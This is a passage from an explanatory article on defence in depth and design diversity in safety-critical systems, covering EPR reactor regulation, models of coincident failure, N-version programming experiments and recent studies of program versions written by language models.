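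Teams also need to ask questions about the specification, which makes strict separation hard to maintain. In an experiment involving NASA and four universities, the coordinators sent every question and answer to all the teams, which risked spreading one programmer's view of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini preferred sending only formal corrections that do not reveal the programmer's reasoning. Boeing gave the need for such exchanges as its main reason for not using diverse software on its 777 airliner. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that Boeing may have drawn the wrong conclusion, because questions from several teams improve the specification and therefore every program written from it.

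Using different programming languages probably adds little when the languages are similar. Typing "=" instead of "==" is a common mistake in C and much rarer in Pascal, but thorough checking might catch such slips anyway. Very different languages could lead programmers to think about the problem differently, but in one experiment, programmers who had to write a control program in Prolog, a language based on logical rules, ended up imitating a conventional language in it. Littlewood and Strigini judged that this probably made the program less reliable without making it usefully different. The evidence for using different specification languages is slightly better. In another experiment, programs written from one formal specification tended to share details that were absent from programs written from equivalent specifications, although the investigators could not find the direct cause. Experiments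 on choosing staff for their different personal characteristics found no benefit.

Using different compilers is cheap and protects against faults that a compiler introduces, but not against mistakes in the program itself. Littlewood and Strigini most strongly recommended using different processors and operating systems, which they considered generally and absolutely necessary. System designers usually buy these parts from others and have no other effective defence against faults in them. Yet Littlewood and Strigini knew of no empirical study of how well this kind of diversity works.

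Data diversity does not need a second program. Designers run identical copies on slightly different inputs, or at slightly different times, so that a fault that stops one copy may not affect the other. In operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies, this arrangement tolerated 82 per cent of software failures. In a separate experiment, failed programs ran again with slightly altered inputs, and the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on the fault.

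Testing can work against diversity. Back-to-back testing runs two versions on the same inputs and looks for disagreements, so testers do not have to work out the right answer every time. But if disagreement is the only sign of a fault, testers will mostly find the faults that affect one version, which a one-out-of-two system would have tolerated anyway. Faults that make both versions give the same wrong answer go undetected. Testers could instead use different methods on each version, but then each version misses some of the tests that might have improved it.

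Despite the weak evidence, European nuclear regulators have adopted many of these practices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that their common position included separate teams and different languages, tools, hardware and tests, and emphasized functional diversity most. The Commission also reviewed the British research and concluded that forced diversity is beneficial but that its effect is hard to quantify.

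Forcing a team to use an unfamiliar method can also make its program less reliable. When managers have no reason to think that one of two methods produces more reliable programs, the better choice under the mathematical models is to use each method for one version. When experience shows that one method is better, either using it for both versions or keeping the mixed pair may be safer. To decide, managers would need to know which demands programs written with each method tend to fail on, and they seldom do.

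## How the two principles differ and what each adds to the other

Defence in depth puts another protection behind the first in case it fails, while diversity reduces the chance that the same cause defeats both. A plant can have one without the other. It may have depth without diversity if its second protection fails for the same reason as the first, or diversity without depth if two very different devices do one job with nothing behind them.

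Preckshot distinguished common-cause failures that affect identical channels, which defeat redundancy, from those that affect different layers, which defeat defence in depth. Diversity can help both within a layer and between layers, so Preckshot called it "complementary" to defence in depth.

Diversity among the channels in a layer doesn't help if the layer's function is the wrong response to an event, because every channel performs that function, however different the equipment. Depth can help because a later layer has a different function and may still work.

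### Four combinations

The low-voltage trip on the reactor's trip breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in the United States had neither depth nor diversity. The breakers shut the reactor down when they open, and designers relied on a spring to open each one when its voltage fell. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, explain that the pivots needed lubrication that nobody provided, and the spring was too weak to move them without it. Every breaker had the same mechanism, so none would open on low voltage. The plant as a whole did have depth, because it had other protections, so any such classification depends on how much of the plant it covers.

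The Space Shuttle's flight computers had diversity without depth. Four redundant computers controlled the vehicle during launch, and a fifth, running different software, could take over from them. Because it would do the same task, the fifth was a spare rather than a later layer of defence. Wyman and Johnson describe a countdown in which the four main computers appeared to fail minutes before launch, and the launch was called off. The problem lay in synchronisation with a common clock, on which all five computers depended.

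The early design of the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor from the French company AREVA, is an example of depth without diversity. One system kept the reactor within its normal limits and another shut it down in an emergency. They were two layers because they had different objectives and acted at different stages, but both ran on the same computer platform, Teleperm XS. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear plants, asked the designers in a 2009 letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*, why a common-mode failure of the two was not a concern.

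The usual American arrangement combines both principles. A control system keeps the reactor in its normal range, a trip system stops the nuclear reaction if control fails, and a third system starts emergency cooling if the first two fail. Wyman and Johnson describe the three as diverse. Preckshot added the operators and their instruments as a fourth layer, the slowest but the most flexible, because people can work out a response to an event nobody planned for.

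### How one fault can pass through several layers

A fault that two layers share can start an accident as well as disable the later layer. Suppose a faulty sensor reads the water level in a vessel as too high. The control system cuts the water supply, and the level falls. If the trip system relies on the same sensor, it does not detect the danger. Preckshot put such interactions in a separate class. The remedy is a way of shutting down or cooling the reactor that does not depend on the shared signal.

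Preckshot described two other ways that instruments can fail to protect the plant. In the first, a flaw disables every channel of a protection system without causing any disturbance, so it can go unnoticed until the system is needed in an accident. The flaw does harm only if the accident happens before someone finds and repairs it, and then the plant needs either a diverse means of doing the same job or another layer that can handle the accident. In the second, the sensors work properly, but the accident changes the conditions around them and makes their readings misleading. Nobody can list such cases in advance, so Preckshot recommended signal diversity, in the hope that at least one reading stays trustworthy.

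### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much each principle contributes. Suppose that a protective function can fail for any of the following reasons:

- The hardware of a single channel fails on 1 demand in 100.
- A design flaw in a computer platform stops every channel on that platform on 1 demand in 1,000.
- The engineers have specified the function wrongly for the event that occurs, again on 1 demand in 1,000, and every channel that performs the function responds wrongly.

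Each layer below has two channels, either of which is enough to act. The two-layer arrangements use identical channels within each layer.

| Arrangement | Calculation | pfd |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, two identical channels | 0.01² + 0.001 + 0.001 | 0.0021 |
| One layer, two channels on different platforms | (0.01 + 0.001)² + 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Two layers with different functions, one platform | 0.001 + (0.01² + 0.001)² | 0.0010 |
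| Two layers with different functions, different platforms | (0.01² + 0.001 + 0.001)² | 0.0000044 |

With two identical channels, hardware failures add little to the total probability of failure. They disable both channels on only 1 demand in 10,000, while the platform flaw and the wrong specification each do so on 1 in 1,000. A third identical channel would lower the total probability of failure per demand only from 0.0021 to 0.0020.

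If the two channels run on different platforms, a flaw in one platform affects only one channel. Each channel then has a 0.011 probability of failing independently, and the probability that both do is about 0.00012. The channels still implement the same specification, so diverse equipment does not reduce the 0.001 probability that a specification error makes both fail.

Adding a second layer on the same platform protects against a mistake in one layer's specification, because the layers have different functions, but it does not protect against failure of the platform. Excluding platform failures, each layer fails with a probability of 0.0011 per demand, and both fail with a probability of about 0.0000012. The shared platform fails on 1 demand in 1,000, so the overall probability of failure is almost exactly 0.001.

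When the layers differ in both function and platform, they share none of the listed causes. Each layer has a pfd of 0.0021, and the product is 0.0000044. Depth alone or equipment diversity alone roughly halves the original figure, because each removes one of two equally likely shared causes and leaves the other. Using both divides the figure by nearly 500.

The last arrangement uses four channels where the single layers use two, but most of its gain would remain with only two channels. With one channel in each layer, on different platforms, each layer has a pfd of 0.012 and the two together have a pfd of 0.00014, about eight times lower than that of two diverse channels in one layer.

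If platform flaws were ten times rarer, however, adding a second layer on the same platform would reduce the pfd to about 0.0001, while using different platforms within one layer would still leave it at 0.0011. Designers who know which shared cause is most likely can therefore tell which principle to apply first.

The low pfd in the bottom row holds only if the second layer can deal with the event in the time available. The two platforms must also fail independently of each other, and so must the two specifications. If one in ten failures of the first layer also disabled the second, the pfd would be 0.00021, nearly fifty times higher. The layers must share no other equipment either. A single signal-processing unit that feeds both and fails on 1 demand in 10,000 would raise the pfd to about 0.0001 and account for almost all of the remaining risk.

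### The EPR's control and safety systems

Regulators in three countries objected to shared equipment and connections of this kind in the EPR, a nuclear reactor already under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France. AREVA and the French electricity company EDF were also seeking approval for a British version. The EPR's instruments and controls ran mostly on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS, developed for the nuclear industry, ran the main protection system. SPPA-T2000, a general industrial system from Siemens, controlled normal operation and provided some of the backup protection.

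The Finnish regulator, STUK, raised questions in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. HSE followed in April 2009 with the most detailed objections. The same company had originally developed both platforms, and many links connected them. Systems of a lower safety class could also send signals into the protection system, including "permissives", which allow or block protective actions. British practice let a protection system send information to less important systems but not receive it from them, so that faults in those systems could not reach it.

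HSE also doubted the reliability figures. The designers claimed a pfd of 0.00001 for the protection system on Teleperm XS and 0.0001 for SPPA-T2000. Nuclear standards and guidance treated 0.0001 as the normal limit for any such claim, and as far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed SPPA-T2000 to the standards for nuclear protection systems. Multiplied together, the two claims gave a combined pfd of 1 in a billion. The equivalent claim at Sizewell B was 1 in 10 million for the most frequent faults, and its second system used hardware logic instead of a computer. The EPR's designers were claiming a pfd a hundred times lower for a pair of systems that was, if anything, less diverse. They could not easily adopt more believable figures, because their own study indicated that these would bring the plant's calculated risk close to or above HSE's basic safety levels.

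In November 2009 the three regulators, including France's ASN, published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They wrote that where a safety system protects against the failure of a control system, "they should not fail together". They found that the EPR's complex links between control and safety systems broke this principle. AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety. The statement did concern the structure of the design, and the regulators identified no particular malfunction. But a safety case that multiplies two systems' probabilities of failure on demand needs evidence that the systems are separate, and the regulators did not have it.

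Britain required the largest set of changes. ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over HSE's nuclear work, lists them:

- Network links would carry information only outward from the protection system, with any exceptions justified one by one.
- Displays and manual controls of the highest safety class would replace the lower-class ones that operators had used to send commands to the protection system.
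- A new backup, the Non-Computerised Safety System, would protect the plant if both computer platforms failed completely.
- The claimed pfd would rise to 0.0001 for Teleperm XS and 0.01 for SPPA-T2000, with 0.001 for the new system.

The outward-only links strengthened defence in depth by restoring independence between layers, while the non-computerised backup added diversity. Neither could have replaced the other, because the backup would not stop a faulty control system from blocking the main protection, and cutting the links would not help against a flaw common to both platforms.

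If all three systems failed independently, the product of their new pfds would again be 1 in a billion, but each figure is now easier to support and one of the systems contains no computer. ONR closed its formal issue in November 2010 but left the designers to justify the figures in combination. It also noted that the protection system, the backup on SPPA-T2000 and the new non-computerised system received some of their sensor signals through the same preprocessing equipment, parts of which used computers. This equipment could be a source of common-cause failure for all three, like the signal-processing unit in the worked example, and ONR asked for more evidence about it.

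In France, EDF instead duplicated some of the protective functions of SPPA-T2000 on Teleperm XS, to cope with a failure of SPPA-T2000 during certain accidents. ASN (2011) called the added system the "noyau dur", or hard core. ASN lifted its reservations in April 2012 (ASN, 2012). The change adds no third technology, so it gives less protection than the British backup against a flaw common to both platforms.

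HSE had noted that the Olkiluoto design in Finland already included a hardware backup, and the remaining dispute was about connections between systems. Nuclear Engineering International reported that STUK approved the overall architecture in 2014, after AREVA had made the safety systems more independent of those used in normal operation. Final approval still required an analysis of possible faults in the automation. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture*, STUK also wanted further assurance that the emergency systems did not rely on the everyday ones.

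### Does one principle include the other?

ONR said the non-computerised system improved the EPR's defence in depth and resolved ONR's main concerns about diversity. Engineers disagree about whether one device should count towards both principles, partly because they define the principles differently.

American practice combines the two principles. Wyman and Johnson wrote "D-in-D&D", and later writers shortened "defence in depth and diversity" to "D3". The practical reason is that US policy requires a diverse means to perform either the same function or a different one if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function. An analyst who assumes that every copy of a program has failed must therefore look for other protection both within the affected layer and outside it. Preckshot's method is used to find the failures that neither diversity nor depth compensates for.

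The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, compared official definitions and found definitions of each term but none of the combined one. Regulators' definitions of defence in depth also differ in whether they mention diversity. The United Arab Emirates uses the IAEA glossary's wording, which includes "diverse" equipment, whereas the South African and Swedish definitions do not mention diversity. The NRC's glossary lists diverse safety functions as part of defence in depth. The IAEA also has a broader definition, under which any second protective measure counts if the safety objective is still met when one measure fails, so two different channels in one layer would qualify.

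The World Nuclear Association's *CORDEL Defence-in-Depth and Diversity* (2018) advises engineers to drop the combined term "D3", treat defence in depth and diversity as related but distinct concepts, and say "levels" instead of "echelons". CORDEL, the association's working group on reactor licensing, blamed inconsistent definitions for difficulties in design and licensing and for added cost. According to the report's summary, designers could once demonstrate diversity with three or four identical sets of equipment in separate divisions, which engineers would now call redundancy.

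Outside the nuclear industry, some authors treat diversity as one way to provide depth. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), the report of the TIGARS project, describes defence in depth for self-driving vehicles as a range, from hardening a single function, for example with diverse channels, to building a resilient architecture that detects failures, confines them and recovers quickly. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, recommends technological diversity to make successive security measures independent, so that one method of attack cannot get past several.

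The TIGARS usage suits a designer choosing among measures, but it can mislead someone counting layers. In the worked example, a reviewer who counted two diverse channels as two layers might multiply their individual pfds of 0.012 and get 0.00014. The true figure is 0.0011, about eight times higher, because both channels follow one specification. Writing diversity into the definition of depth causes the opposite problem, because layers that lack diversity would no longer count. The EPR's control and protection systems on Teleperm XS would then not be defence in depth, and engineers could no longer use the simplest description of the problem, that the design had two layers on one platform.

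CORDEL's separation avoids both mistakes, provided analysts still examine the two principles together, as they do in the American method. CORDEL also wants engineers to keep working on ways to quantify both, so that they can agree when an analysis is complete. They have not yet reached that agreement for diversity. In a report on the diverse systems that back up a reactor's main protection, the IAEA noted that design criteria vary between countries and that there is no consensus on how much diversity is adequate.

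## How often diverse components fail together

Regulators have not settled how much diversity is enough, partly because it is hard to observe how often two diverse channels fail on the same demand. The best evidence comes from software, because researchers can have many people each write a version of the same program, run every version on the same inputs, and count how often versions fail together.

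### N-version programming

In 1978 Chen and Avižienis proposed N-version programming, which applies the idea of hardware redundancy to software. It has five steps:

1. Engineers write one specification.
2. Several teams (N of them) each write a program from it without communicating.
3. Each program, or version, has to pass an acceptance test.
4. In service, all the versions run in parallel on the same inputs.
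5. A voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer.

The vote hides a fault as long as most versions are right. Supporters expected separately written versions to fail independently, which would make the group far more reliable than any single version.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), reported that supporters hoped to save money because each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and because back-to-back testing would make checking cheaper. One proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on the versions rarely failing together.

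### Why separate teams are not enough

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that program versions can fail together even when the teams that wrote them had no influence on one another. Their model, which Littlewood and colleagues explain in their review, assumes that some demands are harder than others. The difficulty of a demand is the chance that a randomly chosen team would write a program that fails on it.

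Suppose that 90 per cent of demands are easy, with a difficulty of 0.0001, and 10 per cent are hard, with a difficulty of 0.01. The pfd of one version is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109.

On any particular demand, the two teams' chances of failure are independent, so the chance that both versions fail is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all demands, this is

0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.01² = 0.0000100.

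Multiplying the two pfds would give 0.0000012, so the versions fail together about eight times as often as they would if their failures were independent. This is because about 92 per cent of the first version's failures occur on hard demands, where the second version is a hundred times as likely to fail as on easy ones.

In general, the chance that both fail equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much difficulty differs between demands. Unless every demand is equally hard, the variance is positive and both fail together more often than independence predicts.

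Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to work in different ways. Each way of working has its own difficulty for each demand. If QA and QB are the average pfds of versions written in the two ways, then

P(both fail) = QA × QB + covariance.

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. Suppose each version still has a hard 10 per cent, but a different 10 per cent. On 80 per cent of demands both versions find the demand easy, and on the other 20 per cent one finds it hard and the other easy:

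0.8 × 0.0001² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.00000021.

The covariance is about −0.00000098, so the two versions fail together less than one-fifth as often as they would if their failures were independent. The table shows how this result changes with the overlap between the two sets of hard demands, with each version's pfd held at 0.00109.

| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | P(both fail) | Compared with independence |
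|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0000100 | 8.4 times higher |
| Half | 0.0000051 | 4.3 times higher |
| One in ten | 0.0000012 | The same |
| None | 0.00000021 | 5.7 times lower |

The versions fail independently only if A's hard demands are exactly as likely as demands in general to be hard for B, which here means one in ten. Two teams solving the same problem are unlikely to achieve that by accident. The same reasoning applies to any two protections that face the same demands, including intrusion detectors and AI models that check the same output.

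Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming that the covariance is negative. Littlewood and Miller found it positive in one set of experimental programs and negative in another, but the negative case was contrived because researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify a claim of negative covariance in a real project.

The benefit of forced diversity also depends on how the system combines its versions. If any one of five versions can act, and managers have three equally good methods, then in the model it is better to spread the versions as evenly as possible across the methods (two, two and one) than to use one method for three versions. With majority voting among three versions, this rule can fail. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases in which three methods are worse than one, and even cases in which three separately written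 versions are worse than three copies of the same version.

These models also describe averages over all the programs that teams might write. A project has one particular pair, and its covariance depends on which demands make both programs fail. The developers don't know those demands, because if they did, they would correct the programs.

### The beta factor

Engineers often use a simpler model for redundant equipment, since nobody can list the difficulty of every demand. The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other channel. If each channel has a pfd of Q, then

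P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. With a Q of 0.001 and a β of 0.05, the pair has a pfd of about 0.000051, and shared causes account for 98 per cent of that. The pair is about 20 times better than one channel but about 50 times worse than if the channels failed independently. If engineers made each channel ten times more reliable and β stayed the same, the pair would become only about ten times more reliable, compared with a hundred times for two independent channels.

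A β of about 0.008 reproduces the example in which both versions share the same hard demands. No β can reproduce the example in which their hard demands differ, because the formula never gives a lower probability of joint failure than independence would. Engineers can estimate β for common hardware such as valves from operating records, if enough similar sets have failed and the causes were recorded, but two newly written programs have no such records.

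### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

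The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

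Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, a 2026 blog post that repeated the calculation. The excess was about 100 standard deviations. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. The common faults occurred in versions from both universities.

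Several versions failed because of similar misunderstandings. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. This fault made more than one of their versions fail on the same input in only eight cases. Two programs can therefore contain the same fault and still fail on mostly different inputs.

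Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They said that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, but that their results did not show it to be useless.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticised the experiment over the next few years. They mainly objected that its programmers had not followed a rigorous N-version process. The programmers were students doing classwork, the acceptance test was short, and nobody had imposed development standards. Avižienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

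In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions were better than those in the critics' own experiments. The average version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The 200 tests only checked whether the programs were fit to enter the experiment, and the students had already done their own testing. One participant with more than ten years' professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student with none.

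The critics also cited an experiment at UCLA in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Developers found 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this did not test independence, which depends on how often versions fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates, and faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

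Joseph raised a better objection, about the definition of failure. If two of three versions give different wrong answers, there is no wrong majority to outvote the right one. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter that finds no majority still delivers no service. The right view depends on the system. A railway signal can turn red when its computers disagree, but an aircraft in flight needs a correct command.

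NASA's experiment with four universities weakened the claim that a better process would make failures independent. Its teams wrote 20 versions with a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was one of the researchers. Over 921,000 inputs, the versions did not fail independently. The average version had a failure rate of 0.006, and the average group of three had a rate of 0.0002, 30 times lower.

The development process does seem to affect how often versions fail together, though. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, stable specifications and a cleaner development protocol greatly reduced the number of coincident failures. This supports the critics' view that careful development helps, but not the assumption that carefully developed versions fail independently.

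### Tens of thousands of programs

Experiments with 20 or 30 versions of one program can show that failures are correlated, but not how the correlation varies between problems. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, used a much larger sample from an online programming competition. They analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification, then checked the findings on 89,402 programs written to 60 specifications.

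In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, a thesis based on the same collection, van der Meulen (2008) reported that a pair of reliable programs in which either can act fails on average about 100 times less often than a single program. Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently. Pairs written in two different languages, chosen from C, C++ and Pascal, did only slightly better than pairs written in one.

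The gain of 100 times is large, but for reliable programs it is well below what independent failures would give. If two programs with a pfd of 0.1 failed independently, the pair would be 10 times better than one program. At a pfd of 0.0001, it would be 10,000 times better. So the more reliable the programs are, the more assuming independence exaggerates the benefit of a second one. The NASA experiment and Knight and Leveson's experiment fit this pattern. The NASA versions were fairly unreliable, and groups of three would have had an average failure rate of at most about 0.0001 if they had failed independently. The observed rate was 0.0002. Knight and Leveson's versions were about ten times more reliable, and their individual failure counts imply a rate of about 0.000001 for independent groups of three. The observed rate was 0.00004, roughly 40 times higher.

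Competition programs are short, and programmers debug them with unusually little feedback, since a website tells them only whether an answer is right. The results are therefore better evidence of how correlation between failures behaves than of how much a reactor operator would gain from diversity.

*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* (Popov, Stankovic and Strigini, 2012) used a large population of such programs to test deliberate differences in programming language and program structure. Some combinations of differences improved the pair's pfd much more than leaving diversity to chance did, but the gains varied widely between combinations and between problems. The data did not support a simple rule such as "the more diversity the better". This agrees with Littlewood and Miller's model, in which a difference in method helps only to the extent that it changes which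 demands are hard.

Finished commercial products may be more diverse than short programs. In a 2007 study of SQL database servers, which store and retrieve data for other software, Gashi, Popov and Strigini collected bug reports for four products and checked whether the inputs that triggered a bug in one server also made the others fail. Very few did, and none made more than two servers fail. Many of the bugs produced wrong results without crashing the server, so a backup that takes over only after a crash would not have helped. The study could not give a pfd for a pair of servers because bug reports do not show how often each triggering input occurs in use.

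### Three versions or one good one

Hatton argued in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997) that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are correlated. He was answering the objection that a project might do better to spend its money on a single program, even if several versions are more reliable than one.

In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average and a group of three on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. To match the group, a single version would have to become about 17 times more reliable for the money the other two would have cost. This is hard because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Three versions may also cost less than three times as much as one because the specification needs writing only once,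 though the voter and the coordination between teams add costs.

A second argument for using several versions is that developers do not know in advance how reliable a program will be. Six of the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, while the worst failed on almost 1 per cent of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe diversity as insurance against getting an unusually bad version. The protection is imperfect, because some groups of three versions in the experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

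There is little evidence on whether multiple versions are worth their cost. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (1985), a second version masked about 70 per cent of the failures of the first, a modest gain if it doubles the cost. When Knight and Leveson replied to their critics, they knew of only one study that had compared multiple versions with other uses of the money. In it, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. This weakens the case for both multiple versions and further testing of a single version, since voting does not mask those faults and testing would probably miss them.

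### Versions written by language models

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, which removes much of the cost objection to N-version programming and has renewed interest in it. Studies in 2024 and 2025 showed that models can write varied programs for the same task, but did not measure whether those programs fail independently. Three experiments in 2026 measured this.

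In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 200 acceptance tests and a million random inputs. They combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests.

On average, the programs were more reliable than the students', and 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. About 85 of those expected coincidences involve a single very unreliable program, so the comparison understates how closely the other programs' failures are linked. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

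Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs written by different agents and in different languages made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 groups of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, against 387 for a single program. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and the groups that failed averaged about 416, so nearly all of them seem to have failed for the same reason. Ron and colleagues took the improvement from voting as confirmation of Hatton's argument. But all 11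 programs written by one agent, OpenAI's Codex, passed every one of the million tests, so voting would have brought no measurable benefit to someone who used only that agent.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 competition problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then compared the failures of every remaining pair. About 66 per cent of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The correlation was stronger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where programs most need protection.

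Majority voting raised the share of fully correct answers from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. This was less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved about a quarter of that expected gain, and groups that mixed models achieved 44 per cent. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

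Programs with different code or different patterns of failure could still share a mistake. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most judged a grid by its overall dimensions instead of its layout.

The best single model, GPT-OSS, was right 98 per cent of the time, and no combination beat it. The case for one good version is stronger here than the one Hatton faced, because a buyer can test models on many problems and pick the best, but a manager cannot have a team write hundreds of programs before choosing it. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. More capable models would probably fail less often, but their remaining failures would not necessarily be independent.

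Almeida and colleagues applied the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models to much larger pools of programs. They had 14 language models write thousands of programs for three competition problems and compared these with programs people had submitted before such models were in common use. They measured how many times more reliable a pair is than a single program when either program in the pair can act. The table gives two of their results. The column for independence is calculated from the pfd.

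| Problem | pfd of each program | If independent | Two human programs | Two model-written programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 (longest cycle in a number sequence) | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors (whether one number divides a factorial) | 0.00001 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Model-written programs shared failures, as human-written programs did. Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one usually gave the best result, because the two kinds tended to fail on different inputs. On the 3n+1 problem, about 43 per cent of human-written programs failed on each of 3,725 inputs, compared with only about 2.5 per cent of programs from commercial models. In a few cases, the programs in a mixed pair failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had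 described.

Some of the most striking figures are poor measures of the second program's value. On the 3n+1 problem, pairing a human program with one from a smaller, freely downloadable model appeared to be 2.9 million times better than using a single program. Almeida and colleagues warn that the human program provided almost all of that reliability, because the model's programs were poor and failed in scattered places. At very low pfds, few faulty programs remain in a pool, and one kind of fault can dominate the result. The problems are also old and public, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

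### Why testing cannot show very low joint failure rates

Civil aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the life of an aircraft type. Engineers usually take this to mean one failure per billion flight hours. To be 95 per cent confident that a computer meets that figure, testers would have to run it for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. With a thousand computers running in parallel, the test would still take 340 years.

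The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered whether N-version programming could avoid the problem. Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested versions is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing that assumption at such low rates takes as long as testing the whole system.

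The problem also appears at much higher failure rates. Suppose two programs each pass the 3,000 or so demands needed to show a pfd below 0.001. If they failed independently, the pair's pfd would be below 0.000001. But if the pair's true pfd were 0.0001, a hundred times that bound, testers would still have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure in those 3,000 demands. Without assuming independence, they can conclude only that the pair's pfd is below 0.001, which they had already shown for each program.

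Knight and Leveson could measure dependence between their versions because the versions failed thousands of times in a million inputs. Highly reliable versions fail too rarely for this, and the experiments with large pools of programs give no reason to expect such versions to fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot show that software meets the failure rates required for life-critical use, whether it is a single program or several combined.

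## Hardening a single function: diverse channels, recovery blocks and monitors

Testing cannot show that a pair of programs almost never fails, so designers who need very high reliability also depend on how the programs check and replace one another. Hardening a function means making it more likely to work, rather than adding a later layer in case it fails. For software that may contain faults, designers mostly use one of three arrangements: diverse channels with a vote, a spare program that runs when the first one's result fails a check, or a complex channel watched by a simple monitor. They then also have to trust the voter, the check or the monitor.

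### Voting among diverse channels

In N-version programming and similar schemes, a voter that compares three channels can discard one wrong output, so the system keeps working without a pause. With only two channels, the voter can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which channel is wrong, so the system has to stop or hand over to something else.

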